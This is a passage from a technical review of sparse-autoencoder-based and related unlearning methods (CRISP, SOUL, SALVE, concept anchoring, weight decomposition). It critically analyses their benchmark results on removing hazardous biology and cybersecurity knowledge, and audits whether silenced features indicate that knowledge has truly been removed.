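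| | CRISP | 27.26 | 38.00 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 49.02 |

The best evidence for CRISP comes from the biology exams. Accuracy on them fell by 2.7 points with CRISP and 9.1 with RMU in Llama, and by 0.8 points with CRISP and 6.5 with RMU in Gemma. The test has only a little over 200 questions, so CRISP's lead is about 14 questions, but it is similar in both models.

CRISP and RMU remove similar amounts of hazardous knowledge. CRISP's score on hazardous questions is 3.6 points lower than RMU's in Llama, or about 23 questions out of 637, and 1.9 points higher in Gemma.

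On cybersecurity, CRISP narrowly has the lowest score on the hazardous questions in both models. In Llama, it scores 1.4 points lower than ELM, a difference of about 14 questions out of nearly 1,000. The computer science test has just 100 questions, so the gap between CRISP's 53% and RMU's 55% in Llama is two questions. The unedited Gemma model scored only 33.90% on the hazardous questions, less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

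Ashuach and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the harmless exams against accuracy on the hazardous ones for all 200 configurations, so the comparison depends less on which configuration was chosen for each method. On biology, CRISP consistently had the best trade-off in both models. On cybersecurity, all three methods performed similarly in Llama, and CRISP and RMU performed similarly in Gemma.

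### What the overall score rewards

The last column combines the other five. Ashuach and colleagues replace the hazardous accuracy $U$ with $100 - U$, rescale the two ratings to run from 0 to 100, and take the harmonic mean, which gives low values extra influence. For biology in Llama, the original model scores

$$\frac{5}{\tfrac{1}{31.71} + \tfrac{1}{76.81} + \tfrac{1}{61.15} + \tfrac{1}{62} + \tfrac{1}{88.5}} = 56.60$$

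and CRISP scores

$$\frac{5}{\tfrac{1}{69.07} + \tfrac{1}{74.13} + \tfrac{1}{60.28} + \tfrac{1}{38.5} + \tfrac{1}{79}} = 60.10 .$$

CRISP raises the first component from 31.71 to 69.07. That change alone would raise the overall score to 70.1, but the other components get worse, so the actual score is 60.1. Most of the difference comes from fluency, which drops from 62 to 38.5.

Fluency also explains most of CRISP's lead over RMU. CRISP's overall score on this task is 7.6 points higher, but the lead would be only 1.6 points if RMU had the same fluency rating. Ashuach and colleagues report that CRISP beats earlier methods by 5 to 34 points on WMDP, but these are differences in overall score on the biology tasks, not in accuracy.

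An unedited model can score higher on this measure than one that has lost most of the hazardous knowledge. RMU cut Llama's biology score from 68.29% to 34.54%, yet the edited model's overall score is lower than the original's. On cybersecurity, the original Gemma scores higher than all three unlearned versions. Perfect unlearning, with hazardous accuracy at 25% and no damage, would have raised its score only from 52.57 to 53.58. A developer who mainly wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a public model would give unlearning more weight than this score does.

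### Fluent writing about viruses

The fluency and concept ratings come from 100 prompts per field, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking". Each model continued each prompt for up to 50 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the results. The rating instructions follow *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models that also uses a 0-to-2 scale for how fully a text includes a given concept.

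The published samples illustrate the ratings. Given the prompt "Viral replication requires host cells", the RMU version of Llama produced a string of "is" and "being". The ELM version wrote "blah blah blah" and refused to talk about the subject. The CRISP version continued with a sensible account of viral proteins and how they manipulate the cell. The difference matters to users such as biology students, who need a model that can still write coherently about viruses.

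But the comparison favours CRISP in two ways. Its coherence loss trains the model on harmless explanations from the same field, and the same Claude model wrote those explanations and the test prompts and did the rating. RMU has no such training, although ELM has its own fluency loss. The researchers also chose each method's configuration without considering fluency, so they may have passed over more fluent versions of RMU. Adding the coherence loss to RMU would show how much of CRISP's lead comes from the SAE features.

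The size of the lead is also uncertain. In Llama, CRISP's average fluency rating on biology was 0.77 and RMU's was 0.56. The published standard deviations are little help in judging this gap, because some are smaller than ratings of 0, 1 and 2 can produce. ELM's fluency ratings in Gemma, for example, average 0.14 with a reported standard deviation of 0.19, but whole-number ratings with that average would have a standard deviation of at least 0.35.

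### Harmless knowledge close to the target

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) argue in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that the exams used to evaluate CRISP are too general to show damage to the harmless knowledge nearest the target, because most high school and college biology has little to do with virology. They used GPT-5.2 to write 100 harmless expert-level questions in each field, on subjects close to the hazardous ones in WMDP.

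RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy only from 72.0% to 69.2% on the high school and college biology exams, but from 98% to 47% on the new biology questions. No human expert checked those questions, but one approved the cybersecurity set, where RMU lowered accuracy from 96% to 46%.

Diamant and colleagues did not test CRISP, and its features might protect nearby knowledge better. But Llama lost 2.7 points on biology exams after CRISP, about as many as Zephyr lost after RMU, so a good exam score does not rule out similar damage.

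### What the selected features respond to

Ashuach and colleagues examined the features that CRISP selected for biology at layer 24 of Llama and layer 14 of Gemma, using the tokens each feature promotes and its description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. They also listed "benign" features, which were more active on the retain set, and "shared" features, which were common in both sets.

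The ten features in Llama form a coherent group that includes viruses, the spread of infectious disease, immune responses, disease surveillance and mosquito-borne illness. Ashuach and colleagues call such features "harmful biosecurity concepts", but doctors and vaccine researchers need all of these concepts too. Gemma's list includes a feature for vaccines. The features separate virology and infectious disease from the rest of biology, as might be expected from the forget and retain sets, but they don't distinguish dangerous virology from harmless virology.

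In Gemma, some feature descriptions seem unrelated to disease. Feature 4008 is labeled "Descriptions of flowers and their seasonal behavior", and feature 11127 is described as responding to financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that 4008 also responds to texts about how viral genomes replicate, and 11127 to texts about poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts. They suggest that either the SAE has mixed several concepts in one feature or the Neuronpedia descriptions are incomplete.

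If feature 4008 represents both flowers and viral replication, suppressing it could affect the model's performance on botany, and only the retention loss would prevent that. If its label is wrong, the selection may be fine, but nobody can check it by reading labels. PISCES has a person reject features that are too broad, whereas CRISP selects features automatically from their activity.

Three more of Gemma's ten features have labels unrelated to disease: economic inequality, ongoing processes and technical codes. The labels for shared features look even less reliable. One of the features most often active in both of Llama's biology sets is described as responding to music. For features like these, the activity counts are better evidence than the descriptions.

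Ashuach and colleagues take the feature analysis as evidence of CRISP's "surgical precision", but it mainly describes which features the rule selects. The paper does not report how active those features are before and after training. Llama's virus feature was among those selected, yet in one sample the edited model still wrote sensibly about viral replication. Without those measurements, it is unclear whether the feature stayed active because the text was harmless, as context-sensitive suppression is meant to allow, or was inactive while the model used other features to represent the same knowledge.

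### Harry Potter and the missing relearning test

An appendix reports CRISP's results on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. In Llama, accuracy fell from 74.19% to 29.52% with CRISP and to 34.19% with RMU. In Gemma, it fell from 63.06% to 25.65% with CRISP and to 29.68% with RMU. CRISP lowered accuracy slightly more in both models, but Llama's text was more fluent after RMU, which also had the better overall score in that model, 58.02 against 53.81.

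This test has no questions on similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels, so it does not measure specificity. The published overall scores match the formula only if MMLU is counted twice, once in its own right and once in place of the missing measure. If MMLU were counted only once, RMU would still be ahead on Llama.

On the project's web page, Ashuach and colleagues describe the outcome as "permanent removal", but in the paper they write that CRISP does not guarantee complete removal. They add that it depends on SAEs that separate concepts well, and that they do not know how well it works in new fields. They leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

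The paper reports no relearning test or attack with adversarial prompts. Its results therefore show that the edited models answer fewer hazardous questions, but don't establish that the knowledge has left the weights. When Suslik and colleagues later retrained models edited with CRISP, the models regained much of their lost accuracy.

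## Feature-based edits in vision and robot models, and edits that need no SAE, December 2025 to October 2026

PISCES, SSPU and CRISP all edit language models and use an SAE to connect activations with weights. Parts of the problem are easier in vision and robot models. An image classifier's final layer is simple enough that a feature edit can go directly into its weights, and edits to a robot model can target mistakes, which nobody wants to keep. Two other designs need no SAE. One gives a concept its own dimension during training, and the other decomposes the weights instead of the activations.

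### Scaling the last layer of an image classifier

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) edited two networks that sort photographs into classes such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. The networks were ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In both, the final layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix to get one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

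Flovik trained an SAE on $x$ and picked, for each class, the feature with the largest average magnitude on images of that class. Let $c_j$ be entry $j$ of this feature's decoder direction. The edit rescales the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects coordinate $j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 \pm \alpha |c_j|) .$$

The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign strengthens it, while $\alpha$ sets how strongly. With $\alpha = 2$, suppression leaves a coordinate with $|c_j| = 0.1$ at 80% of its weight and reduces one with $|c_j| = 0.5$ to zero.

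The factor is the same for every image, so the edit multiplies $x$ by a fixed diagonal matrix, which folds into the weights exactly. But the edit has no gate, so it weakens everything that uses those coordinates, whether or not the feature is present.

This did little harm on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes. Suppressing the church feature cut accuracy on churches to near zero in both networks and hardly affected the other nine classes. Flovik also tried a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, which ResNet-18 had labelled a church. Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the label to golf ball.

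But the task doesn't need features. Flovik got similar results by shifting activations at run time and by using a version of ROME that computes a weight change from a single example image. An even simpler edit would lower the church class's bias until no image could receive that label, without changing how the network ranks the other nine classes. All of these edits leave the earlier layers unchanged, so the network still computes the same information about churches, and a newly trained final layer could probably recover it.

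### Predicting the effect of an edit

Flovik also derived an estimate of how strong a suppression has to be. Ignoring the bias, the logit of class $i$ reaches zero at about

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j} .$$

The numerator is the original logit, and the denominator is the rate at which it falls as $\alpha$ grows. If they are 12 and 4, the image needs an $\alpha$ of about 3. The formula assumes that no factor in the edit has reached its minimum of zero. Once some have, the logit falls more slowly, so the estimate is a lower bound.

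For ResNet-18, the estimate agreed well with the exact threshold and with the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. For the vision transformer, the estimate's assumption failed on most images. Accuracy also collapsed well before the logit reached zero, because a competing class's logit overtook it first. When ResNet-18 was fine-tuned with large batches of 64 to 128 images, Flovik could fully suppress only some of the classes.

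The threshold applies to one class at a time and does not predict side effects, so Flovik found those by making the edits. One feature responded to both church towers and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik's explanation is that the network can also recognise churches by their steeples or stained glass.

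Side effects grew on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Features overlapped more there, and one responded to babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the feature for aquarium fish still worked, but strong edits did more damage to other classes. Shifting activations along the same feature at run time produced nearly identical results, so Flovik concluded that the limiting factor was the features rather than the editing method.

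### Forgetting a robot's mistakes

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied two policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, that sometimes fail to pick up an object but carry on as though they had. The gripper closes on nothing, moves to the destination and opens. They call this state hallucination and present a method, SOUL, to unlearn it.

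SOUL resembles CRISP, in that fine-tuning lowers the activity of chosen SAE features. To choose them, Lee and colleagues sorted recorded runs into clean successes, failures with hallucination and failures without it. They measured each feature separately in each region of the camera image, such as the gripper or the target object, took its highest value in each run and averaged these values within each group. If the averages are $S$ for clean successes, $H$ for failures with hallucination and $N$ for other failures, their forget score simplifies to

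$$2.5H - 1.5S - N .$$

The third group helps separate hallucination from failure in general. A feature that averages 1 in both kinds of failure and 0 in successes scores 1.5, while one active only in hallucinated failures scores 2.5.

The five highest-scoring pairs of region and feature form the forget set $\mathcal{F}$, and the five most closely tied to clean success form the retain set $\mathcal{R}$. With $z$ for a feature's value in its region, the loss is

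$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucinated}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{\mathcal{F}} z^2\Big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{\mathcal{R}} z\Big] .$$

Training updates LoRA adapters to reduce this loss and leaves the SAE frozen. SOUL's second term increases the activation of the success features, whereas CRISP's retain loss keeps activations unchanged. SOUL therefore trains the policy towards good behaviour as well as away from bad behaviour.

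The table gives the results in simulation, as percentages of runs. A clean success is a completed task with no hallucination along the way.

| Policy | Version | Any hallucination | Task success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | SOUL | 44.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Original | 40.0 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
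| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Gradient ascent | 60.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | SOUL | 22.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

SOUL reduced the policies' average hallucination rate from 55.0% to 33.5%. On average, 89% of what had gone right before, counting both successful runs and steps without hallucination, still went right, and 40% of the failed runs became successes. In 50 runs on a physical robot arm, clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points. All the tests used pick-and-place tasks, so the effect on other skills is unknown.

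The paper compares SOUL only with gradient ascent, which trains a policy away from the actions it took in hallucinated runs and ruined both policies here. Ordinary fine-tuning on the successful runs that SOUL also uses would be a harder test, but the paper does not report one.

There is better evidence that the choice of features matters. When Lee and colleagues chose features by their activity over the whole image instead of by region, the hallucination rate fell only to 45.8%. Dropping the retain term mattered less. The hallucination rate was then 36.8%, and clean success fell from 52.2% to 48.3%, so most of the improvement came from suppressing five features.

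### Giving a concept its own dimension

All the edits so far are limited to whatever directions training produced. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose the direction before training. They presented the method at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Their test model is an ordinary autoencoder rather than a sparse one. It takes a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, compresses it into a vector $z$ of four or five numbers, scales $z$ to length 1 and rebuilds the colour. During training, an extra loss pulls examples labelled "red" towards the first axis, $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$:

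$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = 1 - z^\top v .$$

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label. Another loss pushes nearly identical vectors apart so that colours spread over the available space.

To delete red, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the encoder weights that write to the first dimension and the decoder weights that read from it. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0.00 to 0.33, the average for a random output colour. But the error for cyan, the opposite of red, also rose by 0.34. Cyan had ended up at the negative end of the same dimension, so deleting that dimension removed both colours.

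Removing red at run time had spared cyan. In the general formula for that intervention, the strength of removal depends on $\max(0, z^\top v)$, so colours with a negative $z^\top v$ are left unchanged. Deleting weights can't apply this condition, and a clamping hook can't be folded into a matrix for the same reason.

Fraser and Wielopolski avoided this problem by training with two additional losses that push all colours out of the first dimension, especially away from its negative end. These losses dominate early in training, and the anchor loss then draws red into the empty space. Deleting the dimension from the resulting model raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan and the other listed colours at 0.00. The edit doesn't require converting activations to weights, because the concept already occupies known rows and columns of the weight matrices. It doesn't need a gate either, because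 almost nothing else uses the dimension.

These figures come from the most selective of the best-performing models among 60 training runs. Selectivity varied considerably between runs, more than it did for run-time removal in the simpler design.

The method cannot help with a finished model, because its losses shape the representation during training. An ordinary trained model spreads its concepts over overlapping directions, so zeroing one coordinate would partly remove many concepts without fully removing any. A developer could add the same losses in later fine-tuning, but would then have to show that the concept had moved and left no copy elsewhere. Fraser and Wielopolski left open whether anchoring would hold in a transformer, where the residual stream might carry the concept past the anchored layer. A follow-up experiment placed the concept of red along a chosen direction in the residual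 stream of a small transformer, with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not test whether deleting that direction removes the concept. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that deletion may leave traces that help an attacker work out what is missing.

### Breaking up the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights directly. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

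$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Subcomponent $c$ takes the dot product of the input $x$ with its read direction $v_c$ and adds that multiple of its write direction $u_c$ to the output. Subtracting $u_c v_c^\top$ from $W$ deletes the subcomponent and leaves an ordinary matrix of the same size.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, and VPD looks for one in which only a few subcomponents matter on each token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, and training keeps these estimates low. Training also weakens the subcomponents rated unimportant, in whatever combination most changes the model's output, and penalises that change. A decomposition therefore does well only if the subcomponents rated unimportant can be removed in any combination without changing the output much.

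Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The guarantee is imperfect, because a longer search still found combinations that wrecked the output.

For the editing experiment, they chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP output matrix that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. Because colons mostly appear in ordinary text, the edit had to depend on context as well as on the token.

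PISCES edits the same kind of matrix, but one neuron's output vector at a time. A VPD subcomponent covers a pattern across many neurons, with $v_c$ giving the weight of each. In both cases, the inputs to the edited matrix have already passed through the neurons' nonlinear function, so the neurons provide some of the gating that a linear edit lacks.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed elsewhere, and compared their edit with LoRA fine-tuning for the same purpose. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed predictions less than the manual edit did on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more in text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both. They call their example "cherry picked" because they chose a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents.

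They did not compare the edit with one made through SAE features, so there is no evidence that it was more selective. The paper compares VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate whole MLP layers, but not on editing. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and VPD was less prone to splitting one feature into several. It also reproduced the model better when each method used its usual training objective. When both used the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better on tests that differed from its training.

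A follow-up, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), came closer to unlearning. Its method decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen texts and leaves the rest in one large remainder. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for the subcomponents that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to one completion suppressed it and left predictions on other text virtually unchanged. Swapping write directions also made the model give each library the other's abbreviation.

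These clean results depended on including general text in the decomposition. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used only the two target lines, every subcomponent they found had heavy side effects on other text.

CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, was a broader and harder target. The researchers found 1,638 subcomponents for it in the four-layer model, but couldn't delete them all because many also work on other kinds of text. To damage the model's CSS without affecting other languages, they had to pick out the few subcomponents specific to CSS.

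### What could carry over to hazardous knowledge

SOUL is the closest to a method language-model developers could use today, since it fine-tunes large pretrained models. Its three-way comparison would also suit hazardous biology. A developer could look for features that are more active on dangerous virology than on either harmless virology or unrelated text, whereas CRISP compared virology only with general biology. But while a robot gets better at its task when it stops hallucinating, removing virology has no such benefit for a language model and can also remove useful medical knowledge.

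SALVE's edit relies on a final layer with one output per class. A language model's final layer has one output per token, and a dangerous answer consists mostly of ordinary words, so there is no "hazardous" output to turn down. The church example may be more relevant to language models. If a vision model can recognise a church without its tower feature, a language model may also be able to answer a question about a pathogen without the feature that an edit removed.

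Sparse Concept Anchoring works only if the developer is training a new model and knows beforehand which concepts may need to be removed. It is encouraging that the method needed labels for less than 0.1% of the data, but that result is for red, a single, well-defined concept in a model with five dimensions. It may not hold for hazardous biology, which is a large body of facts with no agreed boundary.

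Weight decomposition works on finished models, but its main obstacle is scale. The largest model in these experiments is about a hundredth of the size of the Llama model that PISCES and CRISP edited. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe their Python completions as a relatively easy target and expect knowledge about the world to take more work. They also note that a network may have several redundant mechanisms for one task, and that a decomposition can miss some of them. A mechanism missed during unlearning would leave a copy of the knowledge in the model. A relearning test might expose it, but none of these five papers reports one.

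## Does a silent feature mean that the knowledge is gone? Audits of 2026

CRISP and SOUL train a model until chosen SAE features stop firing on unwanted inputs, and both keep the SAE fixed during training. The SAE learned its features from the original model, so its readings may be misleading after the edit. Several studies from 2026 tested how reliable such readings are. None examined a language model edited by CRISP or a similar method, but their results suggest that a silent feature is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

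### How a feature can fall silent

The information behind a silent feature may be gone, but its signal may instead have dropped below the feature's firing threshold or moved to directions that the encoder does not read.

Suppose a virus feature has a threshold of 1.0, and its signal on some hazardous text is 3.0 before the edit. Training lowers the signal to 0.9, so the SAE now outputs zero for that feature. The model's later layers do not use the SAE, so they still receive the 0.9, which is 30% of the original signal.

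A loss on the feature's activation will not remove the signal that remains below the threshold. The activation there is always zero, so the loss is the same for a signal of 0.9 as for a signal of 0 and no longer pushes it down. The signal may still shrink, because the same weights also process tokens on which the feature is above its threshold.

Suppose the encoder direction is $(1, 0)$ and training turns the signal from $(3, 0)$ to $(0.9, 2.86)$. The encoder again computes 0.9 and the SAE outputs zero, but the signal still has its full length of 3. The later layers learned to read the old direction, so the edited model may give worse answers even though the information is still there.

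Losses without a threshold avoid the first of these problems. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* describes edits to LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several passes. The loss penalises the whole component of the activation along the selected decoder directions, however small. But even when a feature is silent on harmless text, the activation can have a large component along the feature's direction, for instance a negative one. The selected features were more active on cybersecurity text than on Wikipedia text, yet in the early and middle passes the activations on Wikipedia text had more energy along those directions. Removing the whole component can therefore affect harmless text more than cybersecurity text.

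### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the readings

SAE feature values can change a lot even when fine-tuning isn't meant to remove knowledge. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks, including school mathematics and logical reasoning. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers tested, but when Chopra passed them through a fixed SAE, the similarity of the feature values was as low as 0.557.

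Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by about 28% of that length. A difference that large could easily move many features across their thresholds.

Other results make fixed SAEs look more reliable. Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 come from the base model, and Farrell and colleagues checked whether they also work on the chat version. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.886 in the chat model and 0.863 in the base model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares an SAE from a base model with one trained on the instruction-tuned version, and finds that both work about equally well on the tuned model except at the deepest layer.

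These tests measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations overall. Reconstruction can stay accurate even in a badly damaged model, so it doesn't show that the features still mean what they did. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set half the weights of Gemma 3 1B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 64 to about 34,000, yet the original SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in the activations, down from 98.9%. When the researchers trained new SAEs on the intact and pruned models, only 31% of the features matched.

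### Restoring a forgotten class

One way to test whether a model still has the knowledge linked to a silent feature is to switch the feature back on. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* with ViT-B/16 image classifiers, after making them forget either birds in CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) or petrol pumps in Imagenette. They tested 12 unlearning methods, none of which uses SAE features.

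For each class, they selected the 20 or 40 SAE features that best identified it. Deleting these features from the original model cut accuracy on the class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one. They then showed each test image to the original and the unlearned model. If a feature had the values $z_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{unl}}$, they set it in the unlearned model to

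$$z_{\mathrm{unl}} + 10\,(z_{\mathrm{orig}} - z_{\mathrm{unl}})$$

and let the remaining layers classify the result. If the model recognised the class again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the information.

Eight of the 12 methods clearly failed this test, with accuracy on the forgotten class rising above 80% at one or more layers in both datasets. One method, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten class, reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but restoring the features at any of the three layers tested raised it to 100%. Three other methods never passed 50%, and one, EU-K, stayed at 0%.

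The factor of 10 makes the test less conclusive. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 20, ten times its original strength. The added values also come from the original model's response to the same picture, so they contain information about the right answer. Jang and colleagues report no control with equally strong changes to random features.

One of the eight methods, retraining, starts again from the pretrained model and leaves out the forgotten class. Restoration still brought accuracy on birds to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset that would have taught it general features of birds. That is plausible, but the injected values may also be strong enough to produce the answer in a model that has little knowledge of its own.

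EU-K's result is also ambiguous, because the method resets whole layers and retrains them. If the reset layers come after the point of injection, they may be unable to use the old features, whether or not earlier layers still compute them.

### When the test supplies the concept

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with better controls on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They studied six methods for erasing concepts such as cats, nudity or Van Gogh's style. Using an SAE trained on the original generator, they identified features that responded less strongly to the concept after erasure. They combined about 30 of these features into one fixed vector and added it to the erased model's activations, whatever the prompt.

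The concept came back in 40 of the 67 testable combinations of concept and method. A combination counted as a recovery if its images scored significantly higher than images made with random features and its success rate was at least 20 points higher. Recovery occurred in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

The figure of 40 is somewhat generous because it includes successes under either of two rules for choosing layers, which on their own gave 22 and 37, and because the researchers had already used some of the test results to make design choices. They also fixed one vector in advance and tried it on new scenes from a model that had unlearned cats. A detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, and in none when they used random features.

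Even a clear recovery doesn't prove that the erased model still had the concept. In another check, Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat vector while prompting an erased model for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for random features and 2 with no injection. The vector can evidently add a cat to an image when the prompt doesn't ask for one, so some of what the test "recovers" may come from the vector itself.

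Failed recoveries prove even less. The SAE features recovered none of the 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner. A much simpler vector, the average difference between activations with and without the style, recovered nine of them, though the images reproduced the brushwork but not the composition. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed test is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

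### A fixed dictionary after one changed fact

For language models, the closest evidence comes from *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), which measured how well a transcoder trained on the original Gemma-2-2B describes the model after an edit. In each trial, Friedman and Song used MEMIT to change one fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then traced the model's answer back through the transcoder's features, using error terms to account for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

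Their main measure, the replacement score, is roughly the share of the influence on the answer that passes through features rather than error terms. Over 20 trials, it fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. The fixed dictionary had become less accurate where the edit acted, and an average over general text would have hidden this. With more edits, the score fell further, from 0.47 with one edited fact to 0.36 with ten, but only to about 0.35 with a thousand.

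The experiments also show how easily features fall silent. Across 500 single-fact edits, about 27% of the active features on the edited prompt went silent, counting each feature separately at each token. Only about 3% fell by more than the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about other facts, which Friedman and Song used as the limit of ordinary variation. Most of the silent features had therefore dropped only slightly.

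Friedman and Song then trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activations from general Wikipedia text, but this recovered very little of the lost score. They stopped each run once the transcoder worked as well on such text as it had before the edit. Changing one fact makes so little difference on general text that all 20 runs stopped at the first check, after only 100 steps. A dictionary trained on text about the edited fact might recover more.

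The drop may be a different size after unlearning, which tries to suppress a whole subject rather than replace a fact as MEMIT does. Readings after CRISP may be even less reliable, because CRISP trains against the SAE itself, while MEMIT changes the model without using the transcoder.

### Editing and checking with the same SAE

If the selected features still fire on hazardous text after CRISP training, the edit has failed by its own standard. Silent features mean that the training reached its goal, but they don't show how. The check is not independent, because it uses the same SAE that was used to make the edit.

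Measuring the signal before the threshold is applied would reveal the remaining 0.9 in the first example. Testing with a second SAE for the same layer would also be a better check than reusing the one from training. The public SAEs that Chopra used come in three sizes for each layer, so a developer could train against one and test with another. But all of them were trained on the original model, so they could all miss a signal that has moved to a new direction.

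Training a fresh SAE on the edited model would address this more directly. No published study seems to have done so for a model unlearned through SAE features. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* uses a "fresh" SAE in an experiment, but to choose which directions to suppress, not to examine a model afterwards.

Comparing old and new features would also be difficult. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, and only 1–4% of the features matched. A virus feature could therefore be missing from a fresh SAE by chance. Testing whether any of the new features distinguish hazardous text from harmless text would be more informative. But a weak signal might not get its own feature, because SAE training favours descriptions with few active features.

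### What question accuracy adds

Besides silencing features, CRISP's edits lowered accuracy on held-out hazardous questions. This accuracy is measured without an SAE, so a misleading feature reading cannot explain the drop. Accuracy on ordinary biology exams fell much less, which suggests that the models had not just become bad at multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy can also mislead by making unlearning look more selective than it is. In the LLaDA experiments, strong suppression of SAE directions lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 43.0% to 26.8%, while MMLU fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. But when the edited model wrote its own answers to 100 of the cybersecurity questions, 91 were empty.

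The usual scoring method had hidden this because it compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. It counts the most likely letter as the model's answer even if the model would almost never write any of them. On these 100 questions, the median combined probability of the four letters fell from 98% to 0.2%. For 24 questions, the edited model gave the correct letter the highest probability of the four but wrote nothing.

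Such a collapse is less likely in CRISP's case, because the edited Llama still wrote sensible text about viruses in the samples. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model uses its hazardous knowledge less when answering questions. But a weakened or redirected signal could also lower accuracy, and further training might make that signal usable again.

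## An outside comparison and relearning tests, June 2026

In June 2026, Suslik and colleagues ran a relearning test on CRISP, which its developers had not done, and compared it with RMU and PISCES on the same concepts. CRISP was no more selective than RMU, and after retraining, the CRISP models had well over half of their original above-chance accuracy.

The comparison is independent of CRISP but not of PISCES, since Suslik and Geva worked on both the PISCES paper and the comparison paper. The comparison paper mainly introduces EMBER (EMBedding ERasure), which edits a model's token embeddings and can be combined with the other methods.

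### Eighteen concepts, two question formats

The models were Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers reused the 11 concepts from the PISCES experiments and added artificial intelligence, the Covid-19 pandemic, Halloween, heroin, Nazism, Valentine's Day and the Second World War. None of these is a WMDP topic.

For each concept, they prepared 50 test questions about the concept and 50 about similar topics. Every question had a multiple-choice version with four options and an open version that the model answered in its own words. They tried 144 configurations of each method per concept and used separate multiple-choice questions to select one, with a score that combined erasure, retained knowledge and coherent writing.

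The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Choice" means multiple choice, and the last column is multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concept after retraining.

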